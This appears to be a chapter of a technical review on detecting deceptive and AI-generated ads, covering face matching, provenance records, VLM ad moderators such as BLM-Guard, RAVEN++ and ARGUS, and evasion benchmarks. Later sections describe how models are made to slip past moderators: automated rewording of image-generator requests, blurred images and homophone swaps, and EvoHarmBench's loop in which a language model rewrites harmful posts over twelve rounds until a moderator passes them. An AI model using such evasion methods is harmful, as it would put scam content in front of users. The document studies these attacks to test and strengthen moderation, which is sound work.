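Human reviewers aren't a reliable backup. Volunteers in the same study, mostly technical students, correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. For one generator, they identified only 25.2% of the fakes, close to the 24.0% of real clips that they wrongly called fake, so they probably couldn't tell its fakes from real clips. Three of the detectors still had AUROCs of about 80% to 84% on that generator, which suggests that they detected traces that people couldn't see. But the clips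 had no sound, so the volunteers couldn't have noticed a mismatch between voice and lips like the one in the Ronaldo video.

### A list of protected faces

Face matching identifies the person in the ad, whichever tool made the picture. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) describes a check that runs only after the ordinary ad review system flags a suspected scam that appears to show a public figure at risk of impersonation. Meta then compares the face in the ad with the figure's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta determines that the ad is a scam, it blocks the ad.

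The comparison uses embeddings, which Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* describes as numerical representations of a face. A common way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is to measure the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The system reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Switching to a newer generator doesn't help the scammer much, because the fake must still look like the celebrity to attract customers. Tight cropping or heavy blur may prevent a match, but it also makes the celebrity harder to recognize. The method can also catch stolen genuine photographs, which a forensic detector should classify as authentic.

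The easiest way to evade Meta's face matching is to use someone who isn't on its list of protected public figures. The list covered nearly 500,000 people by September 2025, and Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* puts the later total at more than 500,000. Public figures in the UK and EU have to opt in. The list may leave out local doctors and can't include invented ones with generated faces. The system also has no face to compare when an ad uses only a celebrity's cloned voice.

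Even for people on the list, every step has to work. Suppose that the list covers 70% of fake endorsements, that ordinary review suspects 80% of those, that matching recognizes 90% of the faces and that the final check confirms 90% of the scams. The share caught this way is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 45\%$$

Other parts of ad review might catch some of the rest.

Meta reports that, in testing, face matching more than doubled the volume of celebrity scam ads it could detect and remove. User reports of these scams, relative to all ad views, fell by 22% in the first half of 2025. Neither figure measures the share of fake endorsements that Meta catches. The fall in reports may also reflect Meta's other measures against these scams, or fakes that users found harder to notice.

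The Oversight Board faulted Meta for accepting the Ronaldo ad despite saying publicly that it used facial recognition against celebrity deepfakes. But the video was posted a month before Meta announced its test of the technology, which at first covered only a small group of public figures. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well facial recognition works now.

A match doesn't prove that an ad is fake, because many honest ads feature celebrities who agreed to appear. According to *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026), Google requires advertisers to have documented permission before they use a public figure's name, image or voice to suggest an endorsement. A classifier that receives only the ad can't check whether the advertiser has that permission. Meta told the Oversight Board that it leaves its rule against fake personas to specialist teams, partly because someone must establish that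 the person didn't endorse the product. The Board thinks this caution probably lets through a significant amount of scam content to protect a few genuine endorsements. In Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*, a Meta spokesperson calls many of the Board's claims "simply inaccurate".

### Records that travel with the file

A camera, editing program or image generator can attach a signed record to a file. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes. It stores the hash with a statement of how it made or edited the file, and signs both with a secret key. The platform recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If both checks succeed, the platform knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the content since.

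Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without it. Software that resizes or recompresses a picture may discard the record by accident. Some generators add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the picture or sound, which is harder to remove. But a scammer can choose a generator that adds neither a record nor a watermark. Meta told the Oversight Board that the Ronaldo video had no "industry standard indicators" of AI generation, and the uploader hadn't disclosed any. Meta also said it had labeled a large volume of content using metadata and watermarks, but it publishes no figures on how well this works.

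One recent study suggests that provenance metadata is rare in ads. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, describes the study, which was done by Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic media. Resemble checked 971 files from Meta's public ad archive for provenance metadata and found none. The files may have lost their metadata during upload or archiving, so this doesn't show whether the advertisers' original files had any.

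If nearly all ads lack a record, a missing one is weak evidence of fraud. An intact record is more useful to an honest seller who wants to show that a photograph is genuine, but it establishes only where the photograph came from. Even if the before-and-after pictures in the capsule ad had intact records, the ad would still mislead people about the diet.

### Image generators that rarely refuse

Image generators could prevent some fakes by refusing to make them. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often four commercial generators would present a false claim as real evidence. They compiled 1,000 claims that human reviewers had confirmed to be false and requested each one in ten formats, such as a newspaper page, a television news frame and a social media post. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

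| Generator | Company | All requests | Health claims | Newspaper pages | Documentary photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 77.0% | 83.7% | 92.3% | 23.9% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 55.8% | 68.8% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | xAI | 89.4% | 88.3% | 94.0% | 74.6% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | ByteDance | 73.2% | 70.9% | 63.6% | 23.0% |

A language model, GPT-5.4, scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how fully it conveyed the false claim, and only a 5 counted as a success. Its instructions were to consider how convincing the picture was as well, so the success rates partly reflect believability.

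Ye and colleagues also measured believability by having seven VLMs and 20 people rate how much GPT-Image-2's pictures looked like authentic evidence. The VLMs' ratings averaged about 4.1 out of 5 for ordinary requests, and the people's ratings were also high. Each person rated 100 pictures from a sample of 1,000, all of them generated, so there were no genuine newspaper pages or photographs for comparison. The study also didn't test whether anyone believed the claims.

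The low success rates for documentary photos may not come from better safeguards, as the researchers suggest. A photograph with little text can't easily state a whole claim. GPT-Image-2's photos averaged 3.99 on the scale for conveying the claim, so many of the failures probably conveyed most of it.

GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false when the researchers asked, yet still illustrated most of them. Instructing the generator to check the claim first stopped 93.0% of attempts with Nano Banana 2, but only 35.7% with Grok Imagen 2.0. Automated rewording of the requests raised their success rates above 96% for all four generators.

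None of the ten formats is an ad, and the study didn't focus on endorsements, but a fake newspaper page about a cure is close to what a scam seller might put on a landing page. Ordinary safety filters would be little help to an ad reviewer, who would have to read the claim and judge it. A GPT-4o image checker stopped only 10.7% of attempts with GPT-Image-2, probably because a page of false health news contains nothing that looks violent or obscene.

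### Honest fakes and deceptive photographs

Even a perfect forensic detector would show an ad reviewer only whether media had been generated or altered, not whether the ad was deceptive. A furniture shop can use a generated living room to show a real sofa honestly, and a scammer can put a genuine photograph of a doctor beside an invented quotation. Chandra and colleagues label a dubbed video as real if nobody used AI to alter it, and they label a human impersonator's voice as real audio, so a fake endorsement by a skilled mimic would count as "real" in their collection.

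Resemble's study gives a rough idea of how common generated media is in ads. It searched Meta's archive for 509 companies, including Lufthansa and Wayfair, and its own detector flagged 3,379 of 37,768 files (8.9%) as generated. Rijo reports that 70% of the fakes that Resemble labeled were photorealistic, and that only two of the flagged files came from ads whose text mentioned AI. Some of the ads came from retailers, affiliates and scam pages that used the companies' names, not from the companies themselves.

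Resemble, which profits from concern about synthetic media, used its own detector to label the files. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of real files, about 350 of its flags would be wrong. It may also have missed many fakes, since it didn't scan the sound in the main collection. In a smaller set of ads for betting and cryptocurrency brands, 62 of 142 fakes could be identified only by their sound.

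Suppose that 90,000 of the million ads in the earlier example contain generated media, which is close to Resemble's rate, and that these include 6,000 of the 10,000 deceptive ads. A detector that identified generated media perfectly would flag 84,000 honest ads and miss 4,000 deceptive ones. As a test for deception, it would have 60% recall and 6.7% precision.

Signs of generation are much more informative when the platform already has another reason for suspicion. Suppose that 30% of the ads that reach face matching and match a protected face are fake endorsements. If 80% of the fake endorsements and 5% of the genuine ones contain generated speech or video, the probability that a matched ad with generated media is fake is

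$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 87\%$$

These percentages are invented, and the second would rise if more celebrities licensed AI versions of themselves.

Whether an ad is generated can also matter when the ad is otherwise honest, because leaving out a required disclosure could break the law. New York has required some ads to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026, and the EU's AI Act has had disclosure rules since August 2026.

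Some evidence of deception doesn't depend on how the ad was made. The Ronaldo video promoted one game but linked to another, a mismatch that Meta treated as a sign of a scam. The link would have been just as misleading if Ronaldo had recorded the video himself.

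## Models trained to moderate video ads at Kuaishou and Tencent

Kuaishou runs one of China's two dominant short-video apps, and Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large advertising business. Both companies have built vision-language models (VLMs) to review ads. They train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Kuaishou's BLM-Guard reviews short-video ads. Tencent's RAVEN++ finds the moment in a video ad where a violation occurs, and its ARGUS retrains ad-review models when the rules change.

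All three models did well on ordinary ads, but only the ARGUS paper reports a test on ads disguised to get past review. The companies' rules cover vulgar content, prohibited goods and other matters besides deception, so most of the published scores don't measure the detection of deception alone.

### Three frames out of sixteen

BLM-Guard is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the small VLM that had the highest F1 on CHASM after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues collected ads lasting 5 to 45 seconds. Professional moderators had labeled some of them, rule-based filters had flagged others, and the rest were popular ads that drew few complaints. Each label gives one of seven scenarios (such as misleading marketing), a specific violation (such as exaggerated income) and a severity.

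The researchers also wanted the model to explain its decisions, so they had a much larger model, InternVL-3-78B, write examples of reasoning. They first chose which frames the reasoning would refer to by comparing 16 evenly spaced frames from each video with seven phrases that name types of risk, such as "false marketing". They used CLIP, a public model that represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space, and scored each frame by its cosine similarity to the closest phrase.

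They then divided the video into three equal parts and kept the highest-scoring frame from each. This covers the beginning, middle and end but can discard useful evidence. If a 45-second ad shows a fake doctor at second 3 and an invented trial result at second 10, both fall in the first part and only one can be kept. CLIP also measures general resemblance, so a picture of cash may outscore a frame with the false claim in small print.

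InternVL described the pictures, summarized a transcript of the speech and noted whether the two agreed. It then looked for violations, explained their causes and gave a verdict. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BLM-Guard on the results with a loss that has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\text{answer}) + \lambda \, \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{reasoning}} \,\|\, p_{\text{rule}}\big)$$

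The first term penalizes wrong verdicts. The second penalizes reasoning whose wording strays from keywords for the correct scenario and violation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With 5,000 examples, this method reached an F1 of 86.7%, compared with 80.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, which needed 13,000 examples to do as well. The keyword term could teach a model to use the right vocabulary without reasoning any better. But unlike VidScamNet, BLM-Guard writes its reasons before its verdict, so better reasons can lead to better verdicts.

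### Grading answers in groups

For reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues concentrated on hard examples. They ran the fine-tuned model on its training ads four times and collected those it got wrong every time. The model then wrote several responses to each ad, and each response earned a reward with three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{rule}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{critic}}, \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = \sum_k w_k \cdot \text{score}_k$$

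The label reward $r_{\text{rule}}$ is 1 if both the scenario and the violation are right, 0.5 if only the scenario is right, and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the response marks off its reasoning and its answer as required, and 0 otherwise. A second model, the critic, determines the last part. It receives the reasoning, the correct label and the moderation guidelines, writes principles for judging that ad, and scores the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each. The weights $w_k$ reflect the importance of each principle.

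Training depends on how a response compares with the others in its group. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses. Suppose the model writes four responses to an ad that exaggerates how much buyers can earn, and the critic's weights add up to 1.

| Response | Label | Format | Critic | Reward | Advantage |
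|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, sound reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 |
| Right scenario, wrong violation, partly sound reasoning | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Right label, sound reasoning, wrong format | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong scenario, poor reasoning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the first response has an advantage of $(3-2)/0.71 \approx 1.41$. Training makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely. The third response has the right label but an advantage of zero, because its format error lowered its reward to the mean. The second response lost the same amount for a wrong violation and weaker reasoning. If all the responses earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the ad, so the program skips it.

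To keep any single step from changing the model too much, the loss limits the effect of each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(K_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(K_i, 1-B, 1+B)\, A_i\big)$$

Here $K_i$ is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If $B$ is 0.2, the best response stops contributing once it has become 20% more likely. The limit $B$ shrinks during training.

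Most of the gain came from the critic. Reinforcement learning with only the other rewards raised strict accuracy, which requires both the right scenario and the right violation, from 78.3% to 80.1%. Adding the critic raised it to 91.4%. The critic also helped raise a separate score for reasoning quality from 0.781 to 0.845, but this is weaker evidence. A GPT-4o "guide model" gave that score, and the paper uses the same term for the critic in training. If they are the same model, BLM-Guard was trained on feedback from the model that later graded its reasoning.

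Extra rewards can also hurt performance. Yu (2026), in *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding*, trained a VLM to find the moments when finance videos urge viewers to follow an account, join a private chat group or click a link. Yu added small rewards for getting close to the center of the right interval and for the number of events. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the average overlap with the true intervals was 2.2%, compared with 13.5% without the extra rewards. BLM-Guard's gains, by contrast, appear in its accuracy on labeled ads.

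### Scores that don't fit together

Yang and colleagues compared BLM-Guard with eight other models, including its untuned backbone and the five that passed more harmless ads than BLM-Guard did.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Harmless ads passed | Harmful ads caught (two published figures) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (backbone) | 70.1% | 75.5% | 91.8% / 57.6% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
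| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68.2% | 87.5% | 82.3% / 83.5% | 76.9% | 80.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 51.1% | 88.7% | 56.1% / 89.8% | 58.8% | 71.1% |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.9% | 93.1% | 51.9% / 95.0% | 48.5% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.1% | 92.1% | 29.9% / 96.1% | 46.1% | 62.3% |
| QwenGuard-7B | 51.2% | 82.3% | 69.5% / 78.5% | 64.2% | 70.6% |
| BLM-Guard | 91.4% | 78.1% | 95.0% / 96.2% | 97.6% | 96.9% |

According to the caption of the published table, BLM-Guard is best on all metrics, but this is wrong for harmless ads. According to the same table, BLM-Guard gave the correct severity, "none", to 98.6% of the ads without a violation, which is hard to reconcile with it flagging 21.9% of harmless ads.

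The earlier example of a million ads, 1% of them deceptive, shows why the difference matters, assuming BLM-Guard catches 96.2% of the deceptive ads. If it passes 78.1% of the honest ads, it wrongly flags about 217,000 of them, and only 4% of its flags are right. If it passes 98.6%, it wrongly flags about 14,000, and 41% of its flags are right.

There is a further problem. If a model has precision $P$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, the share of harmful ads in its test set must be

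$$\pi = \frac{F P}{F P + R(1 - P)}$$

BLM-Guard's figures imply that about 90% of the test ads were harmful, while those for Qwen2.5-VL-32B imply about 33%. Both models were supposedly tested on the same ads, so some of the columns must use different definitions or contain errors.

The training probably helped, because strict accuracy and F1 both rose with each addition to the rule-based method. But the increase from 70.1% to 91.4% partly reflects familiarity with Kuaishou's labels, which the untuned backbone had not been trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning on 13,000 examples, which reached 79.3%, is a fairer baseline.

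### Finding the offending seconds

A human who checks a flagged video can work faster if the model indicates where to look. Ji, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RAVEN++*, trained a model that names the main category of a violation and its subcategory, explains the decision, and gives the start and end times. They measure the timing by intersection over union (IoU), the time that the predicted and true intervals share divided by the time that they cover together:

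$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{predicted} \cap \text{true}|}{|\text{predicted} \cup \text{true}|}$$

If an invented trial result is on screen from second 12 to second 18 and the model predicts seconds 14 to 22, the intervals overlap for 4 seconds and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.4.

RAVEN++ is first trained on questions and answers that a larger model wrote about ads and moderation rules. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of six rewards. The weights change over three phases, so the model learns to detect violations before it has to locate them.

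| What the reward measures | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Whether there is a violation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Main category | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Subcategory | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Start and end times | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Similarity to a larger model's reasoning | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Human annotators often mark the start and end of a violation imprecisely, so most of the training data is noisy. In its last training stage, RAVEN++ learns from a small set of carefully annotated videos, which a program sorts by the kind of mistake the model makes. When the model misses a violation or gets the main category wrong, the video goes to ordinary fine-tuning, which supplies the right answer. When the model gets the category right but the subcategory, timing or reasoning wrong, the video goes to reinforcement learning with a large weight. Videos the model already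 handles well get a very small weight.

This division makes sense because when every response to a video is equally wrong, no response has an advantage to reinforce, so the model has to be trained on the correct answer. The average IoU was 0.461 after fine-tuning, 0.587 after reinforcement learning on the noisy data and 0.647 after the last stage.

| Measure | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RAVEN (earlier version) | RAVEN++ |
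|---|---|---|---|
| Main category, precision / recall | 80.5% / 77.4% | 82.6% / 78.8% | 87.8% / 82.8% |
| Exaggerated marketing only, precision / recall | 83.2% / 78.7% | 85.1% / 80.1% | 90.5% / 84.0% |
| Subcategory, precision / recall | not given | 60.2% / 58.6% | 69.0% / 65.0% |
| Average IoU | 0.456 | 0.555 | 0.647 |
| Live test, precision / recall | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.1% / 80.3% | 87.3% / 84.7% |

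Ji and colleagues used 5,000 precisely annotated videos for everything except the live test, which ran for one day on 20% of a business platform's traffic. RAVEN++ did about as well in the live test as on the stored videos, so the offline results seem to carry over to current ads. But advertisers had little time to notice the new model and change their ads.

The researchers also trained a version on three categories, including exaggerated marketing, and tested it on two others, vulgar content and prohibited goods. Average IoU was 0.631 on the familiar categories and 0.463 on the new ones. This tested generalization to new kinds of violation, using ads that had not been altered to fool the model.

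### What brief frames and silent text can hide

Yang and colleagues gave every model in their comparison evenly spaced frames and a speech transcript. They don't specify how many frames. If it was 16, as in the preparation of the training data, a 45-second ad would supply one frame about every 2.8 seconds. When something appears once, at a random moment, for $t$ seconds of a video that lasts $T$ seconds, the chance that at least one of $N$ evenly spaced frames catches it is

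$$P(\text{seen}) = \min\left(1, \frac{tN}{T}\right)$$

A claim shown for one second would have a 36% chance of reaching the model in a 45-second ad and would always reach it in a 5-second ad. Moving the same claim around the video and varying how long it stays visible could measure this effect, but Yang and colleagues report no such test.

BLM-Guard also receives no separate transcript of on-screen text. Yang and colleagues left it out because text recognition in short videos is noisy and, they argue, harms the model's reasoning. A VLM can still read words in the frames it receives, though it may miss small or brief ones. The speech transcript won't always contain the missed words, since most of the YouTube scams that Kulsum and colleagues annotated had only background music.

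Yu's results on finance videos from Kuaishou and its larger rival Douyin suggest that the omission could hurt performance. An existing moderation system extracted the on-screen text once per second and passed it to a language model. A VLM that Yu trained on the video without the extracted text did worse on average, and nearly failed on invitations to private chat groups, the most fraud-related of four classes. Yu attributes this to small, short-lived text that the VLM couldn't read.

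Text alone isn't enough either. About half of the events in Yu's test videos had no telltale words on screen, only cues such as a gesture or a QR code. The text-only system found almost none of these, partly because Yu defined them by the absence of such words. A VLM that received both the video and the on-screen text found 60.1% of them. It used 128 frames per video, or about one every 0.8 seconds for a video of average length, and missed many QR codes that appeared for less than a second. Most of the events in this study were harmless requests to like or follow, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well the systems detect fraud.

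Ji and colleagues acknowledge that RAVEN++ has a related weakness. It analyzes the video in isolation and can't detect misleading text over harmless pictures. Such text is a concern at Tencent. *R³* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool there that helps advertisers repair rejected video ads and has to correct violations in both the speech and the on-screen text.

Some developers report results on disguised text separately. *Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small moderation model trained at Hello Group, a Chinese social media company. The model's recall averaged 94.4% across seven ordinary moderation tasks, but was 82.8% on forbidden text that had deliberately been made hard to read in images. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much the disguises reduced recall. But it shows that a model with high average recall on ordinary content can do much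 worse on disguised text.

### Old labels under new rules

Suppose a platform bans fake countdown timers. Its archive may contain thousands of ads with such timers that moderators correctly approved under the old rules. A new model trained on those labels learns to approve ads that the platform now forbids. Relabeling the archive by hand would be slow and expensive.

In *ARGUS*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) have models debate the old labels. Their system handles ads with images and text but not video. They tested it with five new policies, which cover exam tutoring that exploits parents' anxiety, content that makes people anxious about their looks, supposed insider investment tips, high-pressure selling, and health claims for products that aren't medicines. The dataset has about 168,000 ads that broke older rules, 32,700 that broke the new ones and 480,000 that broke none.

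Training has three stages. The model first learns from new examples mixed with about 40% of the old data. In the second stage, it acts as a prosecutor and argues that an old ad breaks a new rule. A second VLM, the defender, looks for an innocent interpretation. A third, the umpire, retrieves the relevant policy clauses and similar labeled examples, then chooses a label $y^*$ and writes a justification $C^*$. These replace the old label as the target for reinforcement learning:

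$$R(y, C) = \mathbf{1}(y = y^*) + \text{sim}(C, C^*)$$

The model's reward is 1 for matching the umpire's label, plus an amount that depends on how similar its reasoning $C$ is to the umpire's. "Adversarial" in the paper's subtitle refers to this debate between models, which involves no attacker.

In one example, an ad promises to teach the core formulas of six years of elementary school math in 15 days. The prosecutor calls this a false claim that exploits parents' anxiety, while the defender calls it a rhetorical way to describe efficient study. The umpire decides that the ad breaks the tutoring rule.

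The third stage covers old ads that the model passes even though it assigns a fairly high probability to a violation. The model generates an explanation of its uncertainty, and the umpire evaluates it along with the other two arguments.

| Training method (same base model) | Recall, older rules | Recall, new rules | Precision, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 85.8% | 44.3% | 37.4% |
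| New examples only | 43.2% | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| New examples and 40% of the old data | 78.5% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| The same aim, with a penalty for changing weights that mattered before | 79.4% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| ARGUS | 84.1% | 83.6% | 79.5% |

Training only on new examples made the model lose about half of what it had learned. ARGUS lost less than two points on the older rules and caught far more violations of the new ones. Removing the prosecutor from the debate lowered recall on the new rules to 69.5%, and removing the defender lowered precision to 68.4% because the model flagged too many legitimate ads.

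ARGUS also did better in a live test on a small share of Tencent's ad traffic. The rate of missed violations, measured by expert rechecking, fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and the false positive rate from 0.35% to 0.32%. The share of ads that needed no human review rose from 68.5% to 76.2%. The paper doesn't report how long the test ran or define the denominator of the first rate. On a public collection of Chinese memes, where the "new policy" concerned defeatist humor, ARGUS had a recall of only 48.2%, compared with 43.5% for training on new examples alone. Its success with ads may therefore depend on Tencent's large archive and fairly explicit rules.

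### Updating a reviewer without retraining all of it

Another approach is to keep the policy outside the model. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system for RedNote posts that stir up hostility between men and women. One model turns each post into a short description that keeps its most suspicious phrases. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000 labeled ones. Each retrieved case counts as a vote for its own label if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold set for that case. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human.

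When the policy changes, moderators only have to update the affected labels in the system's library of cases. Lu and colleagues tested this with a revision that changed 20% of the labels in their dataset. Their system's average recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. A model that kept giving its old answers would lose about that much when a fifth of the labels changed, so the comparison mostly shows how much recall a model loses if it isn't retrained. A platform could add a newly discovered scam to such a library within minutes, but a scammer could still evade detection by making an ad resemble approved cases more than forbidden ones.

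*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a different way of dividing the work between models, tested at Meta on ads whose landing pages may not match their promises. A multimodal model summarizes the ad and the landing page in text, and a text-only model compares the summaries under the policy. Reinforcement learning rewards the multimodal model when its summary leads the text-only model to the right verdict. After a policy change, engineers can retrain only the text-only model. They can also create training examples by editing summaries of honest ads to make them misleading. A version trained without real misleading ads came within 0.2% of the full version's F1 on misleading ads.

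The edited summaries don't train the multimodal model to detect disguised content. If it misses a line of small print, the text model never receives that line. An attacker therefore only needs to keep the incriminating detail out of the summary.

Kuaishou has a system for ordinary short videos that adjusts its moderation policy in response to user feedback. According to *VLM as Policy* (2025), deploying the system cut the rate of user reports by 20%.

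### Two thousand disguised ads

A model's success in adapting to policy changes is little evidence that it will withstand attacks, because a policy change gives the same ad a new correct label, while an attack alters the ad without changing its correct label. High accuracy on ordinary ads does not imply either ability.

Yang and colleagues write that training on mismatches between modalities and reinforcement learning both make BLM-Guard more robust. Their evidence is accuracy on unaltered Kuaishou ads and on five public datasets of pornography, violence, crime and misinformation. The public datasets test whether the model works on unfamiliar content. The hard examples in its training were ads it got wrong, and nobody had revised them to fool it. The RAVEN++ paper also reports no test of its model under attack.

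Ji and colleagues tested ARGUS on 2,000 ads disguised by methods such as blurring images and replacing words with homophones. The last column is calculated from the published recall.

| Model | Recall, ordinary ads | Recall, disguised ads | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuned model | 71.1% | 44.0% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 47.3% | 19% |
| ARGUS | 83.5% | 78.3% | 6% |

This is the best evidence of robustness for any of the three systems, but it is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't establish that the disguised ads were altered versions of the ordinary ones, so part of each drop may come from other differences between the ads. On ordinary ads, the scores for GPT-4o and ARGUS match their recall on tutoring ads alone, while the fine-tuned model's score matches an older base model's average over all five new policies, so the three scores may not be based on the same ads.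 The test also reports only recall, so it doesn't show whether ARGUS flags honest ads that contain blurred pictures or wordplay.

Ji and colleagues suggest that the debates made ARGUS attend to an advertiser's intent instead of surface patterns. A simpler explanation is that ARGUS may have trained on more disguised violations than the other models, because its third training stage searches the archive for subtle and evasive ones. That would still be useful to Tencent, but it would offer less protection against new disguises. The test set was also fixed, whereas real advertisers can revise an ad after each rejection, as the simulated attackers in EvoHarmBench do.

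Tencent and Kuaishou could run a more realistic test, because advertisers edit rejected ads and resubmit them. The companies could collect pairs in which a model rejected the first version of an ad and approved a later one, then have experts check whether the approved version still made the forbidden claim. The pairs in which it did could be used to test robustness to edits that real advertisers chose after seeing the model's decision.

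## Repeated rewriting against a moderator: EvoHarmBench

An advertiser whose ad is rejected can edit it and try again. *EvoHarmBench* (August 2026), a test from Alibaba researchers, imitates this with harmful posts. A language model rewrites the posts, submits them to a moderator and revises its approach over 12 rounds. By the end, averaged across seven leading models used as moderators, 80.3% of the posts got through with their harmful meaning still recognizable. The posts contain only text, and many aren't deceptive ads, but the same method could test an ad-credibility classifier.

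### Counting how much meaning survives

An attack on a text classifier is pointless if it destroys the message. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built this condition into BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that look for biased news, propaganda, false claims and rumors. Its score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

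$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity is a language model's estimate of how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text.

In the fact-checking task, one attack that replaced individual words changed 83% of decisions. Its successful versions had an average semantic similarity of 0.72 and an average character similarity of 0.95, which gives

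$$0.83 \times 0.72 \times 0.95 \approx 0.57$$

Another attack, which paraphrased whole sentences, changed 66% of decisions but scored only 0.07 because its versions had little in common with the originals. Low semantic similarity (0.30) is a good reason for a low score, but low character similarity (0.33) is a weaker one, at least for ads, because a seller can promise the same false cure in a new caption that shares hardly a word with the old one.

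The opposite error is also possible, because a tiny edit can change what a claim means. In one of BODEGA's examples, an attack changed a film's release year from 1986 to 1987. This made a true claim false, so a good classifier should have changed its decision too.

This problem distorted the results of a 2024 contest that used the BODEGA score. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, had people check 100 successful attacks from each of the six teams, all against a fact-checking classifier with adversarial training. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

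| Team | BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Meaning kept, according to people | Decision changed and meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest automatic scores, including the overall winner, OpenFact, did worst when people checked whether the edits preserved the meaning. The organizers chose fact-checking for this test because small edits matter so much there, so the automatic score is probably more reliable for long news articles. But many ads are closer to fact-checking. For example, replacing "12 pounds" with "2 pounds" barely changes a caption's wording but removes most of what it promises.

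### Twelve rounds of revision

EvoHarmBench starts with 5,002 texts that escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. All of them were already disguised in some way. Professional moderators labeled each text with its category, its plain meaning and how its author had hidden that meaning. The researchers then grouped similar texts into 47 patterns and divided these into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 texts each.

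For every cluster, a program repeats four steps:

1. A rewriting model applies one written instruction to all the texts in the cluster.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each new version and gives a reason.
3. A comparison model reads each new version beside the original and rates, from 1 to 5, how well the harmful meaning survives.
4. A reflection model studies the decisions, reasons and ratings, and proposes a better instruction.

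The program keeps the new instruction only if it raises the cluster's score. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a language model from China, fills every role except the moderator's. The researchers picked it partly because it refuses fewer of these requests than the leading models.

Let $b_x$ be 1 if the moderator passes the new version of text $x$, and 0 if it blocks it. Let $c_x$ be the comparison model's rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a cluster of $n$ texts, the program tries to raise the score on the left, and the researchers report the success rate on the right:

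$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x b_x c_x, \qquad \text{ASR@Readable} = \frac{\#\{x : b_x = 1 \text{ and } c_x \geq 0.5\}}{n}$$

Suppose a cluster has three posts that promote a fake investment scheme.

| Post | Moderator | Rating | $c_x$ | $b_x c_x$ | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes it | 5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | Passes it | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No, too little meaning left |
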